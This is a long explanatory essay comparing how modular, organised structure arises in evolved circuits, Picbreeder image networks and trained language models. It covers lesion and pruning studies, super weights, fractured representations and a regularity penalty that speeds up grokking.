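Evolution toward a fixed goal produced circuits without modules, while evolution under changing goals produced circuits with a module for each pair of inputs and a third that combined their results. Within a few thousand generations, the circuits evolved under changing goals could adapt to each switch with one or two mutations, often in a single generation. Circuits evolved toward a fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations to adapt to a new goal, even though it had the same sub-goals as the old one.

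Many different circuits compute the same function, but few of them are modular, and a fixed goal gives those few no advantage. When the goal keeps switching, lineages last if they are only a few mutations away from a solution to the other goal. A modular circuit is close because only one module has to change. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations.

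It is less clear how often nature works this way. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* looked for a link between how modular the networks of chemical reactions in bacteria are and how much the bacteria's surroundings vary. Clune and colleagues cite it as support for the theory, but a later re-examination, *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, questions the link. The theory also doesn't fit every trait. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* suggests that modules in plants and animals may arise without a fluctuating environment, because one genome has to produce different patterns of gene activity in different parts of the body. Modules let a new pattern evolve without disrupting the old ones.

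### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues tested another explanation for modules, which is that connections take material to build and energy to run, and longer ones take longer to carry signals. Their simulated networks received a picture of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to report whether both halves contained one of certain patterns.

Clune and colleagues evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. Some runs selected only for correct answers on all 256 possible pictures. Others also favoured a low sum of squared connection lengths, although this affected selection only 25% of the time. They ran each version 50 times, then changed the question from "both halves?" to "either half?", or the reverse, and counted how many generations networks that had answered the original question perfectly needed to adapt.

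| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median performance | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt, "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt, "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The modules evolved while the goal stayed the same, so they do not require changing goals. Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity, and found perfect ones throughout the range. Selection on performance alone therefore does little to move a population away from non-modular designs, but the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost are modular. Modules did not evolve when mutations simply removed connections ten times as often as they added them, so the effect depended on selection against connection cost.

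Connection costs alone produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective, and the two together produced more. Costs also increased modularity, though by less, on a task that needed information from all eight pixels at once. A follow-up paper, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found that the same cost makes modules form a hierarchy, which further speeds adaptation. These networks are very small, with at most 23 nodes in the picture task, and the quick adaptation depended on the new question having the same two halves as the old one.

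The form of mutation may also affect whether modules arise. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* argues that biological mutations tend to multiply the strength of an interaction rather than add to it. A strength near zero then stays near zero, so networks become sparse, and they also become modular if their goals are modular. Gradient descent adds to weights, so it does not produce sparse wiring in this way.

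### What a mutation can change

Canalization, which keeps development on course despite mutations, seems to work against evolvability. The biologist Conrad Waddington, who named it in 1942, later pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. A small push sends the ball partway up one side, and it rolls back to the valley floor. If most mutations act like small pushes, it is hard to see how new forms arise.

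According to Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart's theory of facilitated variation, a small change in a signal can cause a large change that still works, because the processes that build a body adjust to one another. In an example from Parter and colleagues, if the concentration of growth hormone changes in one part of an embryo's limb bud, bones, muscles, blood vessels and nerves all grow to match. Similarly, many different mutations can change the shape of a finch's beak by altering the amount of a single signalling molecule, so no mutation has to specify the whole beak.

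Parter and colleagues asked how a lineage could acquire this property. Besides the circuits, they evolved RNA, a chain molecule that folds into loops and stems. Its target was a cloverleaf shape in which single stems opened or closed as the goal changed. They then examined every genome one mutation away from the evolved ones. After evolution under changing goals, some of these neighbours did well at earlier goals. At certain trigger positions in the genome, one mutation switched a whole module to another prepared state. Mutations in the circuits also disrupted other modules less, with a median effect of 0.01, compared with 0.04 under a fixed goal.

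Genomes that evolved under changing goals stored information about those goals, and they also adapted faster to some goals that their ancestors had never faced. Parter and colleagues mixed equal numbers of genomes from changing and fixed goals and let them compete on a new goal. When the new goal combined familiar sub-goals in a new way, descendants of the changing-goal genomes took over in about 68% of the RNA runs and 75% of the circuit runs. When one sub-goal was new, such as AND in place of XOR, they took over in about 70% of the circuit runs, but the RNA runs showed no clear difference. Neither group had an advantage on randomly chosen goals.

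This is generalisation, with past goals as the training data and new goals as the test. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Here the bias is in which variations a mutation is likely to produce, and two circuits that compute the same function can have different biases. *How evolution learns to generalise* develops the parallel in terms of learning theory. The closest equivalent in a language model is how quickly it can learn a new task, rather than how well it predicts unfamiliar text. The circuits did better only on goals that treated x and y as one pair and w and z as another.

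The circuits that adapted readily to new goals used more gates than they needed, and their genomes were less robust to mutation than those of the fixed-goal lineages, which adapted more slowly. Canalization alone therefore doesn't guarantee useful variation. When Parter and colleagues stopped changing the goal and selected slightly for smaller circuits, this advantage in adapting declined within a few tens of generations.

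### Specialised units in language models

A language model trains on one fixed goal, predicting the next token, and its training doesn't penalize long connections more than short ones. Judging by the simulations, this might produce a network without clear modules. However, each passage of text combines grammar, facts and reasoning differently, so the training somewhat resembles training on changing goals that share parts.

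The human brain has several specialised networks. One, in the frontal and temporal areas of the left hemisphere in most people, responds selectively to language and is necessary for it (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024, *The language network as a natural kind*). People with damage confined to this network can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic and reason about what others think.

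In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) searched language models for a counterpart to the brain's language network, using the test neuroscientists use on people. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then disabled the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the two. A unit is one number in a layer's output, so a model with 32 layers of width 4,096 has 131,072 units. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", the models then produced gibberish, but they still gave "jumps over the lazy dog" when a random 1% of units was disabled instead. The same approach found specialised units for reasoning in only three of ten models, and for social understanding in four.

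Gibberish alone doesn't show that a model has a language network. Setting units to zero can push a model's activity far outside its normal range, and the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues chose may just have had unusually large values, according to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). It is also hard to tell whether a damaged model can still reason if it can't produce sentences. Martin Schrimpf, a co-author of AlKhamissi's study, told Peterse (2025) that the team had not tested whether everything else still worked. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, found that disabling units with low activity sometimes did more harm than disabling highly active ones. Disabling units selected for mathematics often hurt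 performance on social tasks more than disabling units selected for social tasks.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues used a method that avoids some of these problems. They wrote pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron in the feed-forward parts of the model, they multiplied the difference in its activity between the two questions by how strongly the model's answer depended on that activity. They counted the top 0.1% of neurons as important for the task. To disable these neurons, they replaced each one's activity with its value on the other question, which keeps the activity within a normal range.

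They did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The overlap between the important neurons averaged 12.9% for two tasks of the same kind and 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. The damage was selective too:

| Neurons disabled | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall in accuracy on tasks of different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (mathematics, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
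| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Shared vocabulary could explain some of this grouping, since social tasks mention feelings and physical ones mention materials. To check this, Han and colleagues tested GPT-2, an old model that represents such words but fails the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed only the division between language and everything else.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, separated the effects of wording and ability more directly in five smaller models by tracing which connections between components mattered for each task. Calculating 2 × 1 + 3 relied on similar connections whether the problem used digits or words, but spelling out the same expression without calculating it relied on different ones. The connections used for arithmetic and grammar remained largely separate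 even when both tasks required working out which parts of an expression or sentence belong together.

Finer divisions are less consistent. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports lesions of Chinese-selective and English-selective neurons in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in every model. Only five models also showed significantly more harm to English than Chinese when the English-selective neurons were disabled, and the results depended on how the researchers measured a neuron's importance.

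Han and colleagues argue that specialisation prevents interference. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require grammar, logic and a grasp of people's motives at once, and mixed signals would corrupt each other. If two skills used the same neurons, a training update that improved one would also disturb the other. Since a language model has no energy budget, they conclude that the brain's need to save energy is not necessary for specialisation. That seems right for energy, but many developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every training step and so mildly penalises strong connections.

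Neuron specialisation is also not quite the same as the modularity that Q measures. Han and colleagues compared which neurons matter for which tasks, and these neurons sit side by side in the same layers. They did not measure whether the groups have many connections inside them and few between them.

Models with expert routing have some separation by design, though engineers adopted routing mainly to save computation. An expert does not necessarily specialise in a subject, and some experts matter far more than others. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small set of experts that are pivotal to the models' computation. Developers can also train experts to specialise as brain networks do. Han and colleagues cite work in which this preserved reasoning ability and made the model easier to interpret and steer.

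### Losing layers, weights and half a brain

Brains and artificial networks can both survive large losses and fail after tiny ones, although people often call brains robust and artificial networks brittle. A small stroke in the brainstem, which controls breathing, can kill, while one of the same size elsewhere may cause no noticeable symptoms.

Language models can keep working after losing a large share of their weights, if the right ones are removed. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which developers could delete the smallest 30% to 50% of weights, without retraining, before performance collapsed. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example in small networks whose weights were random and never trained. With a carefully chosen 90% of its weights removed,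 a network could classify pictures of clothes with 78% accuracy. Removing 90% at random left it at 9%, about the level of guessing.

The choice of which units to disable matters less as more are disabled. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), disabling the 0.5% of units most involved in grammar lowered scores on a grammar test by 5.3%, compared with 1.0% for random units. When 5% of units were disabled, scores fell by 15.2% for the grammar units and 12.7% for random ones.

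Removing whole layers affects some abilities much more than others. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed layers one at a time from three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Removing some layers made little difference, but removing certain others sharply reduced scores in mathematics and coding while hardly affecting summaries. The models could still write fluently in many of these cases, but they failed at sums as simple as (7 + 5) − 6 or left brackets unclosed.

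Retraining a pruned model restores some abilities more than others. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from a Llama model, then trained it on answers that the intact model had written. It regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that required it to write out a solution. They also trained pruned models specifically on school mathematics problems. Pruning had lowered Llama's score from 79.3% to 0.9%, and this training raised it to 51.5%. A Qwen model's score had dropped from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that pruned models also tend to repeat themselves, and that ordinary fine-tuning does not fully fix this.

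Models tolerate more damage when their task is easier. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) reports little loss in performance after pruning 30% to 50% of each model and retraining it to summarise a text as a list of numbers, a task that doesn't require generating text.

At the other extreme, deleting a single weight can ruin a model that has billions of them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) named such weights "super weights" in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. They cause unusually large activity in the same place whatever the input. According to Apple's *The Super Weight*, deleting the only super weight in one model with 7 billion weights made the output meaningless, while deleting thousands of other exceptional weights, some of them larger, did far less harm.

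Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and measured perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it indicates roughly how many equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, so the damaged model predicted text little better than if it had given every token in its vocabulary the same probability. But its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a single test can miss most of the damage. Perplexity also rose sharply in four other models. In five more, the researchers chose weights by size alone, and deleting them had no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or size may be the wrong way to find them.

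Groups of weights can also be critical. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes a core, made up of 1% of the weights, that several languages share. Setting these weights to zero raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude, whereas lesions aimed at one language did more selective harm.

Even this kind of damage can be largely repaired. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to one row of weights. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance through a new mechanism spread over many weights, without restoring the original one. A weight can therefore be essential to a finished model even though the model could have worked without it.

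Recovery in people also depends on what is lost and when. Many adults regain some language in the months after a stroke, but often not all of it. Han and colleagues note that children who have a hemisphere removed early in life to treat epilepsy can develop close-to-normal cognitive abilities. Neither a brain nor a language model regrows the missing part as a flatworm does. The remaining brain tissue reorganises through its own activity and experience, whereas a frozen model stays damaged until a developer resumes training.

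Shrestha and colleagues examined a version of Llama that had lost a similar fraction, half of its layers. Even after training on about 94 billion more tokens, and after they fine-tuned it again, it kept only 49% of the original score on school mathematics. This doesn't show that brains recover better in general. The two hemispheres are largely alike, and a young child's brain is still developing, so the remaining half can take over much of the work. A model's layers work in sequence, so removing half of them removes half the steps in every calculation. Shrestha and colleagues leave open whether more training could restore the rest of the score.

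## Networks with the same output and different insides

Disabling parts of a network can show which parts an ability depends on, but not whether the network stores a piece of knowledge once or in several separate copies. Two networks can behave identically and still differ in this way. The difference should matter when the networks have to change, because correcting one copy would leave the others unchanged.

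*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website where people breed images, bred the first network over dozens of generations. The second was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the first one's picture. The bred network makes the skull mostly from symmetrical parts, whereas the trained one makes it from irregular fragments. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models resemble the trained network more than the bred one.

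### How visitors bred a skull

The website Picbreeder ran from 2008 until about 2016. Each visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The site then produced a new generation by randomly altering the parents, and by combining them if there were several. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could breed from it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 9,758 published pictures.

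A small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network draws each picture pixel by pixel. For each pixel, it takes in the horizontal position x, the vertical position y, the distance from the centre and a constant 1, and it outputs the hue, saturation and brightness.

The units in these networks apply different functions to their inputs. One is a bell curve,

Gaussian(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1

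which has the same value at x and −x. A unit that applies it to horizontal position therefore produces matching left and right halves. So does any later unit that depends on horizontal position only through this one. A sine function produces stripes in a similar way. Biological development inspired the design: an embryo can use the same genes to build both arms, and these networks can use the same units to draw both halves of a face.

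Picbreeder's networks also grew as they evolved, using an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies). They started with one hidden unit and five connections, according to Woolley and Stanley's *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011). A mutation can change a weight, add a connection or insert a new unit into an existing connection, so new units can build on patterns that older ones produce.

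The skull took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them were not trying to make a skull. Left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, followed by a rough face with eyes and a mouth, and then the skull.

### Training a second network to draw it

In the evolved network, connections run irregularly between early, middle and late units. Kumar and colleagues first converted it to ordinary layers:

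1. Sort the units into layers, so that every unit comes after the ones that feed it.
2. Where a connection skips some layers, add units that pass its value along unchanged.
3. Connect every unit to all the units in the next layer, with a weight of zero wherever the evolved network had no connection.

The converted network has 12 layers and draws exactly the same skull. Kumar and colleagues then gave this layout new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the skull's colour at every pixel of a 256-by-256 grid. They call this SGD, although every step used all the pixels rather than a random batch.

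Training could in principle have found the organised solution, since the converted network is one possible setting of the same weights. The conversion was necessary for training because gradient descent on the original evolved wiring got stuck in all three attempts and never produced the skull.

This task makes a network unusually easy to inspect because each possible input corresponds to one pixel, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Each hidden unit's activity can be shown as a picture in the same way. A language model has too many possible inputs to list like this.

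In the evolved network, symmetry appears in early layers and persists through later ones. Different units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The whole network has only 24 distinct patterns, and the other units just pass these along. The trained network has far more patterns, many with fine, irregular detail. The left and right halves of its patterns don't match until the final output.

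Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture at each setting. One weight in the evolved network controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually breaks the symmetry and distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues picked the most favorable examples from each network, but they also published the complete set.

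A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple swings the stem without changing the fruit, while weights that resize the trained apple also change its stem. The fragments remained when Kumar and colleagues replaced the mixture of functions with the single simple function that many ordinary networks use.

These judgements are based on pictures of three networks from an archive of thousands. Huizinga and colleagues had earlier found that weights with such orderly effects were common in Picbreeder networks, so the skull is probably not a rare exception. But people chose these pictures, and a network that produced ugly or chaotic offspring would have had fewer descendants.

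### Looking along other directions

The trained network might be organised in a way that pictures of single units don't reveal. If h is the list of activities in a layer and W is the grid of weights leading out of it, the next layer receives Wh. For any rotation R,

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

so the rotated activities carry the same information, and a clean "mouth" feature could be a mixture of many units.

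Kumar and colleagues checked this in two ways. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. In the trained network, pictures drawn along those directions looked slightly more organised than pictures of single units, but far less organised than in the evolved network. They also shifted a random column of a layer's weights in a random direction, which amounts to changing one weight in a randomly rotated version of the layer. The evolved network's skull still changed in orderly ways, while the trained network's was still distorted.

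A simple argument supports their conclusion in the case of symmetry. Every unit is a weighted sum of the features along any other set of directions, so if those features were all symmetrical, every unit would be too. Since many units are lopsided, no rotation can make all the layer's features symmetrical. The argument doesn't rule out a direction that controls the mouth alone, and random shifts would be unlikely to find one.

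### What the skull might mean for language models

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do the same job, and entangled because changing one thing also changes unrelated things. The evolved skull network comes close to the opposite, a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent regularities are represented separately. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce fracture and entanglement, including in language models.

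They think the order of learning is part of the reason. The evolved skull inherited its symmetry from ancestors that were already symmetrical. Pretraining mixes arithmetic and calculus from the start. Predicting calculus text requires some arithmetic, and a model that hasn't yet learned a general way to do arithmetic may learn shortcuts that work only in calculus. Children learn to count years before they see calculus, and would probably ignore it if they saw it sooner.

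If this happens widely, a model that learned a better way to do arithmetic in calculus would not use it in physics. It would also have trouble where training data are sparse, because it would have no general rule to apply. Kumar and colleagues add that fracture may help explain why single units in large models often respond to unrelated concepts.

Their evidence from large models consists mostly of inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 got both right. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but failed at the same task with words. An OpenAI image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

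These are old models, and each test had only three trials. The errors could come from separate mechanisms for pencils and chickens, or from one adding mechanism that sometimes received the wrong numbers. GPT-4's later success could likewise come from a single general method, or from enough separate ones to cover every case that people try. A fractured network can draw a perfect skull, so better behaviour alone can't refute the hypothesis.

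Evidence from inside language models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite research on a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The model appeared to track the board through many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares, rather than the few rules a person would learn. However, Kisako and colleagues traced similar connections for sums in digits and in words, which is consistent with a unified mechanism for arithmetic, at least for small sums.

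Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, also find signs of both unified and fragmented representations. Language models represent days of the week and colours in simple, regular arrangements. Yet GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3% when researchers altered prompts without changing their meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have unified representations of well-covered topics and fragmented representations of thinly covered ones.

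The skull example also differs from language training in an important way, because the network saw every pixel, leaving no new cases on which a general rule could have helped. The error did not favour symmetry over two separately memorised halves. A language model sees the same regularities in a huge variety of sentences, too many to memorise, which makes it more likely to learn shared rules. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that more data and larger size were enough for ordinary networks to generalise across tasks built from shared parts. Their result concerns behaviour, so it doesn't settle how those networks are organised inside, but it weakens the claim that conventional training can't capture such structure.

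Kumar and colleagues wonder what would happen if one network had to draw two skulls, eight, or trillions. At some point, treating symmetry as a single rule might become the easiest way to reduce the error.

### Five differences between the two skulls

The evolved and trained skull networks differ in several ways besides the method that set their weights. The trained network had a fixed target and was densely wired from the start. The evolved network was sparse and grew gradually. The people guiding its evolution had no target, and people tend to like symmetry. Any of these differences could explain at least part of the contrast in internal structure.

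Woolley and Stanley took six greyscale pictures that Picbreeder users had evolved and ran the same evolutionary software with each picture as a fixed target. A computer, instead of users, selected the networks whose output came closest to the target. Evolution produced much larger networks than the originals for simple pictures and never reached the target for complex ones.

The algorithm had already produced these pictures, so it was capable of doing so. Woolley and Stanley blame the use of a target picture. A crescent doesn't look much like a skull, so selection for similarity to the skull would discard it, even though the original skull picture evolved from a crescent. Selection instead favours small immediate improvements, which add up to a piecemeal solution.

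Evolution by mutation therefore doesn't guarantee a compact network. But the experiment both added a target and removed human choice, so we can't separate their effects. Woolley and Stanley cite work on novelty search, an algorithm that selects networks only for behaving in new ways. With no person choosing, it solved misleading mazes more often than a search aimed at the exit, and with smaller networks. This suggests that having no fixed target can help by itself. However, a small network isn't necessarily well organised, and neither experiment measured organisation directly.

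In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) changed the wiring but kept gradient descent and the fixed target. In one experiment, they preserved the sparse wiring of a converted Picbreeder network and randomised its other weights. With the right settings, training produced many symmetrical units but never recovered the evolved solution.

They also looked for good wiring without using the evolved network as a guide. Their method trains a dense network, finds pairs of units in the same layer with similar activity, and removes one unit from each pair. It then trains the remaining units further and repeats the process. For the skull, this cut 5,477 weights to 1,404 and then to 343. Each round left about a quarter of the weights, as would removing half the units in every layer. The remaining units had clearer shapes and more symmetry.

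Three other pruning methods left networks of similar size, but their units looked disorganised, so sparsity alone was not enough to produce organisation. Depth also mattered. The pruned skull network was clearly organised with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13, and the best depth differed for other pictures. Do and colleagues can roughly predict the best depth from how much a picture's file shrinks under compression, but their predictions have a margin of six layers either way, so they still have to search.

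To measure organisation, the researchers changed each weight slightly and had a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, compare the results. The score is the share of weights for which the model output "yes". The three other pruning methods all scored zero on the skull, butterfly and apple. The new method scored above zero on all three, and its scores were higher with optimisers that fitted the pictures more closely.

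It is not clear what these scores measure. In the main text, "yes" means that the picture still shows the same object, but in the appendix's prompt it means that the content has clearly changed. Even under the main text's definition, a network could score well because many of its weights hardly matter. The pictures of individual units are better evidence, though they also depend on judgement by eye.

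Do and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the narrow range of good depths. For a target with P basic parts and a network with L layers of W units, they say that the organised share of all accurate solutions is at most

W! / ((W − P)! × W^(P(L−1)))

With P = 3, W = 6 and L = 2, the share is 120/216, or about 0.56. The paper's table gives 0.0026 for the same case, and a later step in the argument uses a value close to 1. These three figures can't all be right, so the theory doesn't yet explain the observed effect of depth.

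They also trained a single network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, and found no organisation even after pruning. This doesn't answer the question about many skulls, because the three objects have less in common than three skulls would.

### Replacing the people

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder in May 2026 with vision-language models in place of the visitors. They used the same kind of networks and evolution, and set no target. In each session, Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a published picture or from random ones, selected parents for 20 generations, and then published a result. They ran each experiment for 2,000 sessions and repeated it six times.

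They scored the archives on how well the pictures matched the names of 1,824 everyday objects, and on how varied the pictures were, both in appearance and in what their captions said. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Who selected | Match to everyday objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
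| Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

With its standard instructions, the model produced recognisable objects nearly as well as people did, but with hardly more variety than random choice. It published dozens of near-copies of the same fox or fishbone and kept breeding from the same few pictures. People made bigger jumps between subjects. One lineage they bred went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while the ancestors of a similar car bred by the model included a car seat and a dashboard.

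Giving the model a different personality from a list of 1,000 in each session raised the variety of captions slightly above the human level. This result overstates the improvement, because 10% to 20% of those archives were noisy patterns that received widely differing captions. More memory didn't reliably help. When the model could see its previous ten turns, it published many nearly identical images of soda cans.

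Human choice therefore affected what Picbreeder discovered. It is unknown whether it also affected the networks' internal organisation, because Earle and colleagues measured the pictures and their ancestry, not the hidden units. Their archive would allow a direct test. If networks that a model bred without a target were as orderly inside as the skull network that people bred, human taste would not be the cause of that order.

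The experiments vary the possible causes in different combinations:

| Experiment | Search method | Fixed target | Wiring | Grows | Selection by | Result inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder | Mutation | No | Sparse | Yes | People | Organised |
| Kumar and colleagues | Gradient descent | Yes | Dense | No | Error | Fractured |
| Woolley and Stanley | Mutation | Yes | Sparse | Yes | Error | Larger networks, or no match |
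| Do and colleagues | Gradient descent | Yes | Sparse after pruning | No | Error | Partly organised |
| Earle and colleagues | Mutation | No | Sparse | Yes | Vision-language model | Not measured |

Gradient descent can't be the whole explanation, because it produced partly organised networks when given the right wiring, and mutation did badly with a fixed target. Human choice may not be essential, because simulated circuits also evolved useful modules when their goals kept changing but had parts in common. The effect of gradual growth is the hardest to judge. Networks grew gradually in both Picbreeder and Woolley and Stanley's experiment, so growth isn't sufficient, but no experiment here removed only growth.

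### A penalty for irregular activity

If a fixed target is part of the problem, one solution is to add a second aim that favours regularity. Sheppard and colleagues did this in November 2026 with a "unified factored organizer". It is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. Regular patterns survive this better than irregular ones. Each training step works as follows:

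1. Record the activity of each unit in the main network across many inputs, and rescale it so that the main network can't reduce the penalty just by making its activity weaker.
2. Squeeze each record into as few as two numbers and reconstruct it.
3. Adjust the main network to reduce its task error plus λ times the reconstruction error, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Adjust the organizer using only the parts that it reconstructed best, which can be as little as 10% of the total.

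Without the selection in the last step, the organizer would gradually learn to reproduce irregular activity, and the pressure to remove it would fade. Another version of the method records the activity of a whole layer on one input at a time, which is more practical for large datasets.

Sheppard and colleagues first trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly. In successful runs, many more units were symmetrical or showed the butterfly's main shape. Results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the small body slightly less accurately. More regular activity is close to what the penalty directly rewards, so it doesn't show that the networks had become more capable.

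A better test is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts solving new ones only much later. Sheppard and colleagues used division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 1/2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. They trained a small transformer on half of the 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the other half.

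In a typical run, the network solved the training problems within 1,000 steps but got almost none of the problems it hadn't trained on right for tens of thousands more. Then its accuracy on those problems rose quickly to 99%. Nanda and colleagues had already shown that the regular structure behind such a jump forms gradually, well before accuracy improves. Sheppard and colleagues hoped to detect that structure early and strengthen it.

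With weight decay alone, the network took a median of 98,000 steps to reach 99% on the unseen problems. The table shows the medians with an organizer added. All eight runs succeeded within the 150,000-step limit except where noted in the table.

| What the organizer reconstructs | Trained on the most regular parts | Trained on everything | Random and never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8 runs) | 79,000 | 92,000 |
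| One attention connection across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| A layer's units on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| A layer's attention on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

The best version was about 12 times as fast as weight decay alone, but part of the gain came from having any narrow bottleneck at all. When applied to a layer's attention, an organizer with fixed random weights cut the time from 98,000 steps to 33,000, and training the organizer on the most regular parts cut it to 13,000. Learning what regular activity looks like seems to help, but in the layer's attention the trained organizer was only two to three times as fast as the random one.

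Without weight decay, the ordinary network needed a median of 1,255,000 steps. The fastest organizer needed 11,000, about 114 times fewer, but two of its eight runs did not succeed within 4 million steps. The version that reconstructs single units succeeded in only one run. Both versions that work on whole layers succeeded in every run, taking 66,000 and 16,000 steps.

These figures count the main network's steps and leave out the extra computation for the organizer. Sheppard and colleagues tuned their method by trial and error, but for weight decay they chose a level that gave reliable grokking at around 100,000 steps. Stronger weight decay might have narrowed the gap.

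The experiment still measured a link between regular activity and success on unseen cases, which the skull comparison did not. It is uncertain how far this result extends to language. One exact rule covers all 9,312 division problems, while language has many overlapping rules and exceptions, and a penalty strong enough to remove irregular activity might also remove useful detail. The method also assumes inputs of a fixed length in which each position has the same role, so it would need changes to work on ordinary text.

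### Proofs, training methods and sparse knowledge

Kumar and colleagues predict that fracture does the most harm where data are sparse, because plentiful examples can make up for missing general rules. They particularly expect models to be clumsy at the frontiers of research. Grokking gives this some support on a small scale. Sheppard and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number of training steps needed to generalize grows exponentially as the training set shrinks.

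Research results are harder to interpret. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain formulas. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), ranked the result the year's most important in computational complexity so far.

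The models had no existing proof to copy, so they can clearly go well beyond existing results. This counts against a strong form of the prediction, that fracture prevents original work. Either the models' mathematical knowledge is not badly fractured, or fracture hinders them less than Kumar and colleagues expect.

The proofs can't show which kind of internal structure produced them. A problem can be unsolved even though the ideas needed to solve it appear in thousands of papers, so a new theorem isn't necessarily in an area where data are sparse. Proofs are also unusually easy to check, so a model with many separate, partly redundant methods could try one after another and keep whatever worked.

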